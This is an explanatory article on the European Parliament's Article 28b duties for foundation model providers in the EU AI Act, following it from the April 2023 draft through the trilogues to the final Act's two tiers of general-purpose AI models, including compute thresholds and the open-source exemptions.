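# Article 28b: the European Parliament's June 2023 duties for foundation model providers, and what became of them

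## What was Article 28b?

Article 28b was a list of duties for companies that build foundation models, the large, general AI models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament wrote it into its version of the EU's AI Act in June 2023 and took that version into negotiations with the EU's national governments. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covers these models in Articles 51 to 55, under the name "general-purpose AI models". Those articles keep some of Parliament's phrases but omit several of its duties.

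### How the EU makes a regulation

An EU regulation is a law that binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own version. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, must then both agree on the same text.

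In practice, Parliament and the Council each draw up an amended version of the proposal. Then a few negotiators from each side meet in closed sessions called trilogues, with the Commission present, and agree on a single text. Both bodies vote on that text, and the EU publishes it as law in its Official Journal.

The AI Act took a little over three years to become law. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position, called a "general approach", on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The trilogues ended in a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the deal in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the final law is dated 13 June 2024.

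When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council's text was almost finished. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the paper that went to ministers, records that the member states' ambassadors had agreed on 18 November to forward the text to ministers without changes. Parliament had another six months before fixing its opening position, and was the only one of the three institutions with time to react.

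### Why a general model did not fit the proposal

The European Commission had set out to regulate how people use AI, and to leave most uses alone. It considered binding requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk, but chose them for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Cost was a large part of the reasoning, because limiting the rules this way would keep the burden on companies "to a minimum" while still covering the uses most likely to hurt someone.

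The Commission sorted uses of AI into levels of risk. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a digest of the proposal, gives examples of each. The EU would ban uses at the top level, such as social scoring by governments. Below them came high-risk uses, including scoring exams, assisting in robotic surgery and judging the reliability of evidence for the police. The Commission proposed no new rules for the lowest level, which included spam filters, AI in video games and the vast majority of other applications. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider, the company that develops it or has it developed, would have to check it against requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

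Under the Commission's proposal, whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", that is, the use its provider intended. The Commission took this idea from product safety law, where it works well enough because a toy or a medical device is made for a particular use.

A large language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft a birthday message, summarise a contract or mark an exam, and its developer need not have any of these uses in mind. Suppose one company trains such a model and a second company builds an exam-marking tool on it. Under the Commission's proposal, the second company is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the data and the accuracy of the result. But the first company chose the data and trained the model, and the second may be unable to inspect it. The high-risk duties don't apply to the first company, because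 it has put nothing on the market with a high-risk purpose. The Commission did foresee suppliers of "pre-trained models", but in recital 60, part of the explanatory preamble, it wrote only that they should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies they supply.

There is a case for regulating uses rather than models. Harm comes from uses, the law would still cover the exam-marking tool, and a rule on the model itself also affects the makers of many harmless applications. But some faults begin in the model and appear in every product built on it, and the companies that make those products may be unable to fix them. Most of the difference between the Commission's draft and Parliament's version came from how much weight each institution gave this problem.

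### Two answers

The Council proposed Article 4b, which covered "general purpose AI systems". Any such system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt in a later legal act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A provider would be exempt if it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith.

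Parliament regulated the foundation model itself, before anyone had built a product on it, and wrote the duties directly into the text of the law. The Council's Presidency later compared this with the Council's approach in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing note from the last weeks of the trilogues. It thought the two bodies had targeted different parts of the supply chain but seemed to share the same concerns.

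Parliament saw foundation models as a case of companies depending on suppliers they cannot control, and it placed Article 28b after two other articles on that problem. Article 28 originally set out when an importer, distributor or user takes on a provider's responsibilities. Parliament widened it to cover everyone along the "AI value chain", then added Article 28a, against unfair contract terms that larger companies impose on small ones, and Article 28b. The letters follow the EU practice for inserting new articles between existing ones. The new Article 28 also required the provider of a foundation model to supply technical documentation and other help when somebody integrated the model directly into a high-risk system.

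Parliament gave its reasons in four recitals, 60e to 60h, published with its other amendments in the Official Journal of 23 January 2024 (European Parliament, 2024). The main reason was the downstream company's "lack of control over the foundation model's development and the consequent power imbalance". Members also wrote that uncertainty about how foundation models would evolve made it more important to settle the legal position of their providers. They added that the new duties did not turn foundation models into high-risk systems.

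Some high-risk systems needed an outside body to certify them before sale, but Parliament judged that the expertise to certify foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It therefore relied on providers to assess their own models, for example by involving independent experts.

### What counted as a foundation model

Parliament's definition, in Article 3(1c), set three conditions for a foundation model. Its developer had to have trained it on "broad data at scale" and designed it to produce general rather than specialised output, and people had to be able to adapt it to many different tasks.

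All three conditions had to hold. The preamble adds that the model may handle one kind of data or several and may be trained by any method. It excludes pre-trained models built for a narrower set of applications that cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Parliament called these "simple multi-purpose AI systems" and argued that they are easier to interpret and so behave more predictably.

Parliament distinguished the foundation model from the system that people use. ChatGPT is a system, with an interface, settings and filters, and the GPT model underneath it is the foundation model. One model can underlie many systems. Parliament separately defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people can put to many uses "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", but Article 28b did not depend on that definition.

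The Council made no such distinction. Its definition covered any system that its provider intended for generally applicable functions, such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. A simple speech-recognition component could probably have fallen under the Council's rules but not Parliament's. The final Act regulates the model, as Parliament proposed, but uses a name derived from the Council's.

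### The vote

Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, steered the AI Act through Parliament as rapporteurs. They published a first draft report in April 2022. By 14 April 2023, the drafters had reached the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), which already dealt with foundation models but changed again before the vote.

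On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the session summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members voted on the whole package, which also covered facial recognition, predictive policing and emotion recognition, among other things, so the margin is weak evidence of their views on Article 28b. The file then went back to the lead committees so that negotiations with the Council could begin. The amendments were not yet binding on any company.

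### The duties in Article 28b

Article 28b had four paragraphs. Under the adopted text, the provider of a foundation model had to do the following:

- Paragraph 1: before the model goes on the market or into service, make sure it complies with the article, whether it ships alone, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence.
- Paragraph 2(a): show that it has identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain.
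- Paragraph 2(b): use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the sources and on bias.
- Paragraph 2(c): design and test the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle.
- Paragraph 2(d): apply standards that cut energy use, resource use and waste, and build the model so that its consumption is measurable.
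- Paragraph 2(e): write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers, the companies that build on the model.
- Paragraph 2(f): set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance.
- Paragraph 2(g): register the model in an EU database.
- Paragraph 3: keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after launch.
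- Paragraph 4(a), generative AI only: meet the draft Act's transparency rule for systems that interact with people.
- Paragraph 4(b), generative AI only: train the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression.
- Paragraph 4(c), generative AI only: publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its use of copyrighted training data.

Paragraph 2 applied to every foundation model, and paragraph 4 added duties for models used in systems "specifically intended to generate" content such as complex text, images, audio or video. Paragraph 4 also applied to any company that specialised somebody else's foundation model into a generative system.

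Article 28b set out what providers had to address but not how much effort was enough. The word "appropriate" occurs six times in points (a) to (c) of paragraph 2. The end of that paragraph required providers to follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, including as reflected in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In June 2023, no harmonised standards existed for this law.

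Points 2(a) to 2(d) and 4(b) govern how the model is made: what data may go into it, what testing must achieve, and what safeguards training must build in. Points 2(e), 2(g) and 4(c) and paragraph 3 cover paperwork. In the trilogues, the Council's Presidency proposed a merged text that it said contained "only very limited obligations" and that relied on codes of practice for the detail. In the final law, several of the duties on how to make a model became duties to describe it, and others bind only the providers of the most capable models.

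### The law today

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, mainly by postponing the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, counts eleven changes and reports no rollback of anything already in force, which would include Articles 51 to 55.

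## How was it drafted, and what was cut before the vote?

Parliament wrote Article 28b in about two months in the spring of 2023. Benifei and Tudorache, the two rapporteurs, proposed much of its content in mid-March, and the drafters had a nearly complete article by 14 April. Before the committee vote of 11 May, they cut a paragraph that would have required providers to check who was using their models and for what.

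### From high-risk to a separate category

Members had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the argument urgent. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that by March 2023 the rapporteurs wanted to classify as high-risk any AI system that could produce complex text without human oversight, including ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all." He had a point, since a chatbot that drafts birthday messages would have carried the same duties as a tool that marks exams.

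On 14 March the rapporteurs presented a fuller text on general-purpose AI, which Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, summarised from a report by Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet. Its definition of general-purpose AI was already close to the one Parliament adopted for foundation models. Providers would have had to have a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability audited externally, deal with biases in the training data, and document the risks they could not remove. All of these duties reached Article 28b in some form, though the audit requirement became much looser. The March text also treated any company that substantially modified a general-purpose system and distributed or deployed it as the provider of a high-risk system. Meyer concluded that Parliament and the Council were roughly in agreement.

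Within a month, the drafters had given up on classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk simply for being general-purpose. They instead created a separate category, foundation models, with its own list of duties.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. Members registered 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month that year up to mid-October, when the group collected its data. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Over the whole period, about two-thirds of the meetings were with industry and trade associations, and one in ten were with civil society. According to minutes of a Microsoft meeting with the Commission that March, the company asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology."

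The timing fits, but it is weak evidence of cause. Voss was making a similar argument inside Parliament, and members' meetings leave few records because freedom of information requests don't cover them. The companies also didn't get what Microsoft had asked for, since Article 28b regulated the technology, though Microsoft later told national governments that it preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's.

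Only fragments of the political groups' positions on foundation models are public. The rapporteurs' groups, the Socialists and Democrats and Renew, initially wanted the models classed as high-risk, and Voss resisted this for the EPP. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that Microsoft's ethics staff had pressed her for voluntary commitments, while OpenAI had assured her of its efforts on safety and asked for "flexibility". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that the new category was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, recalls that the parties disagreed over the rules. She adds that placing the rules in the part of the Act on high-risk uses led to inconsistencies, because Parliament also insisted that foundation models were not high-risk as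 such.

### The draft of 14 April

The leaked compromise text of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, is plainly a working paper. It marks changes from the previous version in blue, the paragraph numbers in Article 28b jump from 1a to 4, and one cross-reference points to the wrong paragraph. It still uses the term "foundational model" and defines it as a kind of AI system.

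The drafters named two problems in the preamble. The first was that downstream companies lacked control over models that others had built, which Parliament kept as its main reason in June. The second was that these systems could do tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for and could have unexpected effects, so the drafters wanted extensive testing for "unforeseen vulnerabilities", including by competent outside evaluators.

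Most of the duties that Parliament adopted in June were already there in nearly the same words. The energy duty came later, and the drafters afterwards reworded the clauses on independent experts and on copyrighted training data. The larger changes were to the duties that applied after a model's release:

| Subject | Draft of 14 April 2023 | June text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of business customers | Provider collects identity papers and a self-certification before giving access | Nothing | Nothing |
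| Customers' uses | Random checks, and monitoring of public incidents, for the model's lifetime | Nothing | No checks on customers |
| Serious incidents | Every foundation model provider notifies national authorities | Nothing in Article 28b | Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office |
| Help for firms using a model through an interface | Duty in Article 28b(5) | Recital 60f | Duty to keep documentation up to date |
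| Large training runs | AI Office sets thresholds and keeps records | Kept | Compute threshold with legal effect |

### The customer checks

The missing paragraph, Article 28b(6), would have required "know your business customer" checks. Banks must make similar checks on who their clients are to prevent money laundering.

Before letting a downstream company use its model, a provider had to collect the company's name, address, telephone number, email address and trade register number (if it had one), along with a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. The company also had to certify that it would use the model only in ways that complied with EU law.

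The drafters seem to have taken this list from Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which requires online marketplaces to collect the same information from the traders who sell on them. They left out the trader's payment details and adapted the self-certification. In the item on trade registers, they forgot to replace the word "trader", though traders have no other role in the article.

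After release, the provider had to keep checking "throughout the model's lifetime", by taking random samples and watching for public incidents. The checks were to cover customers' intended and actual uses of the model. If the provider found a serious incident or a breach of EU law, it had to notify the national supervisory authority without undue delay, which would have meant reporting on its own customers.

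A company that sells access over the internet could have done much of this, because it has accounts, contracts and billing records and can see at least some of the traffic. But the draft article also covered models "distributed through open source", and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot demand an identity document first or sample what people do with their copies. Read literally, paragraph 6 would have made open release of a foundation model close to impossible. The checks also had gaps. They covered companies that build AI systems on the model, but not private people misusing a chatbot, and a dishonest company could sign the self-certification anyway.

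### The deal and the committee vote

Members were still asking for stronger rules when the draft leaked. On 17 April, twelve of them published an open letter calling for rules on AI tools beyond those already listed as high-risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023).

The groups reached a political deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes bargaining until the last moment, mostly over subjects other than foundation models. The EPP defeated a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications, and in return accepted a wider ban on biometric identification. The Greens secured high-risk status for some AI in critical infrastructure, and the centre-left secured it for the recommender systems of the largest platforms. The members confirmed the stricter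 duties they had already proposed for foundation models. Euractiv noted one significant late change in this area, a duty to design generative models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

A Parliament official told the outlet that all groups would have to support the compromise and could not table alternatives, with a partial exception for the EPP on biometrics. This is another reason not to infer much about Article 28b from the vote totals. Wodecki (2023), in *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*, reported that the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees approved the package on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

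By then the customer checks were gone. The law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of the committee text, *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, lists duties on risk, data, documentation, sustainability and registration, but no customer checks. The June text, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't include them either.

Nobody involved appears to have explained the cut in public, and Euractiv did not report a reason in its account of the deal. Plausible reasons include the difficulty with open-source models and the awkwardness of making companies police their customers. Lobbying is also possible, but all of these are guesses.

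In its July 2023 recommendations for the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, still asked for providers of general-purpose systems to carry out "know-your-customer" checks throughout a product's lifetime, to tackle widely dispersed harms at the source. The negotiators did not take this up, and Articles 51 to 55 of the final Act contain no duty to identify customers.

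### Incident reports come back

The duty to report serious incidents was cut along with the rest of paragraph 6. The June text still required incident reporting only for high-risk systems, under Article 62, which dated from the Commission's proposal. If a foundation model caused serious harm through a product outside the high-risk list, Article 28b did not require its provider to report it.

The duty to report serious incidents returned in the December 2023 deal. Kutterer, working from a leaked compromise text, lists monitoring and reporting such incidents among the extra duties for models with systemic risk, the final Act's upper tier. Parliament approved the resulting wording on 13 March 2024, in a text that replaced its June amendments, according to a European Parliament note. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information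 about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The April draft used the same phrase, but it is common in EU law and does not prove that the final wording came from that draft.

The April version of the reporting duty would have bound every foundation model provider, but the duty that returned in the final Act binds only those in the upper tier. Reports now go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities "as appropriate". Under the April version, they would have gone to national authorities alone. That version would also have required providers to report any breach of EU law they found. The final Act instead covers serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules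 that protect fundamental rights.

Article 55 of the final version requires providers to keep track of incidents but doesn't specify how, even though incidents mostly happen in products that other companies run. The April draft paired the reporting duty with checks that would have helped providers learn of them. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can follow to show compliance, partly fills this gap by pointing them to outside sources such as media reports and incident databases. That is close to the monitoring of public incidents that Parliament dropped.

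### Cooperation through an interface

Many companies never hold a copy of the model they build on. They send requests to it through an API, a programming interface on the provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model. The documentation that the company with the exam-marking tool received when it signed up may be out of date a year later.

Article 28b(5) of the April draft required the provider to keep cooperating with the downstream company for as long as the service continued. The provider could end that duty by transferring the model itself, with extensive information on the data and the development process, or by restricting the service so that the downstream company could comply with the Act without further help.

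This clause survived as Recital 60f of the June text, which repeats it almost word for word but changes "shall extend" to "should extend". Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot create duties by themselves. When somebody integrated a model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 required the provider to help, and a court could have used the recital to decide how long that help had to last. For every other product built on an API, the change left the downstream company with little to enforce.

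### Large training runs

Both the April draft and the June text defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful AI model that needs computing resources "above a very high threshold". Neither gave a number, leaving that to the AI Office, which Parliament wanted to set up as an independent EU body. The office would issue and update guidelines on the thresholds, "record and monitor known instances" of large runs, and publish an annual report on the development, spread and use of foundation models, with policy options.

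Of the April ideas outside the list of duties, this one survived best. The June text kept the definition in Article 3(1e) and the Office's task in Article 56b(r), with minor wording changes. But the idea had almost no consequences for developers, because crossing the threshold brought no extra duties and no clause required companies to announce a run. Under the April draft, companies would have reported computing power and training time when registering a model in the EU database, but they would have registered it only when it went on the market, after training had ended. For runs still under way, the Office would have depended on what companies chose to disclose in its regular meetings with them.

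Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs in the upper tier, where providers have more duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Parliament had instead wanted officials to monitor large training runs and report on them.

This threshold seems to have come from researchers outside the institutions rather than from the June clause. Kutterer traces the suggestion to them and writes that using a compute figure to identify risky models entered the legislative debate late. In the trilogues, the negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Parliament had written down the general idea by April 2023, months before anyone attached a number to it, but no public document shows whether the negotiators were building on its clause.

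## Whom did it cover, and why does the final law have two tiers?

Parliament's rules applied to foundation models of any size, with no minimum for computing power, users or turnover. Every provider had the same duties, apart from extra ones for generative AI. The final Act sorts providers into two tiers. The negotiators agreed on that split in the autumn of 2023 and were still changing where to divide the two groups in the week of the final deal.

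### One rule for every model

Paragraph 1 covered every way of releasing a model. Its list of release methods, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), the official record of the 14 June votes, ends with "other distribution channels" to include any that Parliament had not named. "Putting into service" also included a company's own use, so a bank that trained a foundation model and kept it in-house would probably have owed the same duties as OpenAI.

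Coverage depended only on the definition, which set no numerical threshold. A model with a few hundred million parameters (the values adjusted in training, and the usual measure of a model's size) and training data scraped from the web might or might not have counted, since Parliament never said how much data was "at scale". Members wanted the rule to be general. In recital 60h they wrote that assessments of foundation models should be "independent of distribution channels, modality, development methods", presumably so that a provider could not lighten its duties by changing how it trained or released the model.

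Article 2(5d) exempted pre-release research, testing and development from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. Parliament made some allowances for small companies without removing any of their duties. Authorities had to consider a company's size when they set a fine, and the Commission had to pay particular attention to small firms when it wrote guidelines on Article 28b. Every provider, whatever its size, could "experiment" with how it met the duty to run a quality management system.

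### The open-source exemption

Parliament wanted to protect open-source AI, and its text exempted most of it from the Act, but not foundation models. Members cited Commission research finding that free and open-source software could contribute between EUR 65 billion and EUR 95 billion to the EU's GDP. Under Article 2(5e), the Act would not apply to AI components under free and open-source licences unless a provider put them on the market as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. The article ends, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3."

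So a student who published a small language model could have had to comply with all of Article 28b, while one who published a small program for recognising birds would have had no duties. Parliament only encouraged developers of other open components to document their work, for example with model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model does and how its makers tested it.

Members did not explain the exception in their recitals on open source. The most likely reason is that a fault in a model affects the products built on it whether or not anyone paid for the model.

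Paragraph 1 expressly covered models provided under open-source licences, but recital 12b made the position less clear. In it, members wrote that putting open-source components on an open repository should not count as placing them on the market unless the developer made money from them, for instance by charging for technical support. If that applied to foundation models too, a volunteer group that uploaded a model for free would never have triggered paragraph 1. A recital cannot override an article, however, so the group would have been unwise to rely on recital 12b.

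### The objections

On 30 June 2023, about two weeks after the vote, more than 150 executives published an open letter against the draft Act. The signatories included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens, the chief AI scientist of Meta (Fortune, 2023), and leaders from Mistral AI, a new French company that was building its own foundation models (TNW, 2023).

In their letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, the executives objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* quotes their warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop or use such systems. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw from European models, and a productivity gap would open between Europe and the United States. The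 Decoder's *More than 150 European companies say EU AI Act is a bad idea* (2023) reported that, instead of rigid compliance, they wanted a body of industry experts to monitor how the law worked.

A threshold would not have answered this complaint. The executives were defending the Commission's original idea that the law should regulate uses, and on that view rules for models are misplaced whatever the model's size. Surprisingly, many of the signatories were buyers of AI. Renault and Heineken were far more likely to build on somebody else's model than to train one, and Article 28b would have given them documentation from their suppliers. Presumably they feared higher prices or fewer models more than they valued the documentation. Nobody can check the prediction that companies would leave, because Parliament's text never took effect.

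The open-source developers accepted some duties but wanted different ones. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), Parliament's rules on foundation models prompted six organisations to publish a joint paper on 26 July. They were Open Future, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and two groups that build open models and datasets, EleutherAI and LAION. In the fifth recommendation in EleutherAI's copy of the paper, they asked the negotiators to tailor Article 28b and set "proportional requirements" that treated different uses and ways of developing a model differently, including open source.

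Open-source projects are usually upstream, meaning that other people use their code or models to make products. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* argued that the Act might regulate these projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems", which would not suit individual developers or non-profit research groups and could discourage them from publishing at all.

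This was a better argument than the executives'. A large company can spread the cost of a quality management system and ten years of record-keeping over millions of customers. A non-profit that gives its model away has no customers to charge, and its contributors may leave long before the ten years are up. But not all of the coalition's members were small players. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face runs a business hosting other people's models.

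#### The problem of fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. Parliament's text did not make clear whether Article 28b covered these companies.

Suppose a travel company fine-tuned a model on its customer emails to make a booking assistant. Under paragraph 4, it would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data, but Parliament did not say whether this meant only the emails or also the billions of web pages used to train the original model, which the company had never seen.

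The June text also left unclear whether a fine-tuned model was a new foundation model, with a new provider who had all the duties in paragraph 2. The text had a concept for changes to a product, "substantial modification", but its definition depended on the requirements for high-risk systems or on a change in the intended purpose. Neither test fits a model that has no intended purpose and is not high-risk. An assistant for booking flights was probably too narrow to meet the definition of a foundation model, but a model fine-tuned to follow instructions better, or to work in Estonian, would still have been general.

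#### Sorting models by capability

The outside researchers who suggested a compute threshold wanted the duties to depend on how capable a model was. Training compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer knows approximately how much it will use before training starts, the amount tends to rise with capability, and its cost gives some idea of what the developer can afford to spend on testing.

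But the threshold measures computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so a fixed number will slowly let through models it was meant to catch. Both compromise texts from the end of 2023 therefore gave the Commission power to change the figure in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

### The case for covering everyone

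Parliament's main reason for Article 28b was that downstream companies could not control the models they depended on, a problem that has little to do with model size. If the exam-marking tool from the first section marks some pupils unfairly because of the data behind its model, the model's size hardly matters to them. The company that made the tool has the same trouble finding the fault whether the model has three billion parameters or three hundred billion.

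Smaller models can also surprise their makers. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, explains that training on huge quantities of unlabelled data can produce abilities that developers never envisioned. A provider can't promise that a model is harmless without testing it, but a rule that excuses small models from testing relies on that promise. Campaigners such as Sarah Chander already thought the category of foundation models was too narrow.

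Open models weaken this case somewhat. A company that holds a copy of the model can test it, retrain it and keep using the same version for years, which a customer of an online service cannot do. But the company still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it.

The case for covering every provider is also stronger for some duties than for others. Downstream companies need to know what a model can do and where it fails, so there is good reason to require documentation from all providers. It is much harder to see why a university group with a few hundred users should have to demonstrate that it has reduced risks to democracy. A uniform rule imposed both duties on every provider, and the negotiators began to separate them in October.

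### From one tier to two

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the national governments. In October it suggested basic duties for all foundation models, heavier ones for a "very capable" group, and separate rules for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. Parliament's negotiators were open to the idea. The talks stalled in November, when France, Germany and Italy called for self-regulation instead. The Commission then offered compromise drafts.

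#### The text of 28 November

The Presidency sent one such draft to the national governments on 28 November, in a Council of the EU briefing note that also compared Parliament's approach with the Council's. The draft replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divides these models into two groups.

Every provider had to evaluate its model, document it, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It also had to make sure people could detect the model's output as artificial. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against attack, and work with the Commission on codes of practice.

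A model could enter the upper group in any of three ways:

- It had "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models. The law would presume this if training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
- It had a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. The law would presume this once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.
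- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

The United States had adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations a month earlier, in an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. By outside estimates, which OpenAI has not confirmed, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so under this draft it would most likely have entered the upper group through its business customers.

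The Presidency also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The draft itself had none.

#### The text of 6 December

The next version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dates from 6 December, when the last trilogue began. In eight days the drafters had made these changes:

- They lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and added the word "cumulative", which makes it harder for a company to stay under the figure by splitting training into stages.
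- They took the number of business users out of the article on classification.
- They moved model evaluation from the list for every provider to the list for the upper group, and added adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and reporting on energy use.
- They moved the rule on marking AI output to another part of the Act.
- They wrote in an exemption for open-source models, leaving only the two copyright-related duties, unless the model had systemic risk.

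The draft shows signs of having been written in a rushed week. The open-source exemption appears in two different articles, with a note that one of them should be deleted. The clause on decisions by the AI Office refers to models equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", although by then that clause was itself point b).

Dropping the number of users left the upper tier addressing a different worry from the one behind Article 28b. Parliament had worried about companies that depend on a supplier they can't control, and the number of business users is a fair measure of how many such companies a model has. Computing power doesn't measure that dependence. A recital of the 6 December draft lists the dangers the drafters had in mind, including help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control. These are dangers of very capable models,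 whoever builds on them. In an article on the deal subtitled *From "High" to "Systemic" Risk*, Kutterer examines whether the upper tier still fits the Commission's original plan to regulate by risk. It fits only loosely, because the Commission had sorted uses, while a compute threshold sorts models before anybody has used them.

Why the threshold fell is less clear. Without the user count, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have left the upper tier empty on the day the Act passed, so the negotiators needed a lower number for the tier to cover any models. This explanation is an inference from the two drafts, and no public document from the negotiators confirms it.

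### The two tiers today

The final Act follows the December draft closely. Article 51 keeps the draft's test of high-impact capabilities and threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, again include having 10,000 business users. Reaching that number no longer puts a model in the upper tier automatically, but the Commission has to take it into account, along with the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results and the number of individual users.

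Under Article 52, a provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission publishes a list of upper-tier models.

#### What counts as a general-purpose model

The final Act doesn't set a clear minimum threshold for the lower tier. Its definition covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that the negotiators preferred a definition that was too broad to one that left out relevant businesses, and raises the possibility that this will lead to years of litigation.

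The 6 December draft gave a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission turned this into a more usable test in its July 2025 guidelines. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video. The threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. It is only a guide. A model far above it that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, and the Commission can still count a smaller model that is unusually general.

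The same guidelines deal with fine-tuning, which Parliament had left open. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, its duties cover only what it changed. The travel company with the booking assistant would use far less than a third.

#### The open-source exception

Under Article 53(2), providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream companies. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use.

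Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because publishing a model reveals little about the data behind it. The exemptions don't apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold. The December drafters gave part of the reason in their recital on systemic risk, which lists a model's release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect the danger. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

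Many models that people call open would fail the first condition. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, and licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a user threshold. "Open-weight", which means only that anyone can download the parameters, is therefore a broader term than "open source" in the Act.

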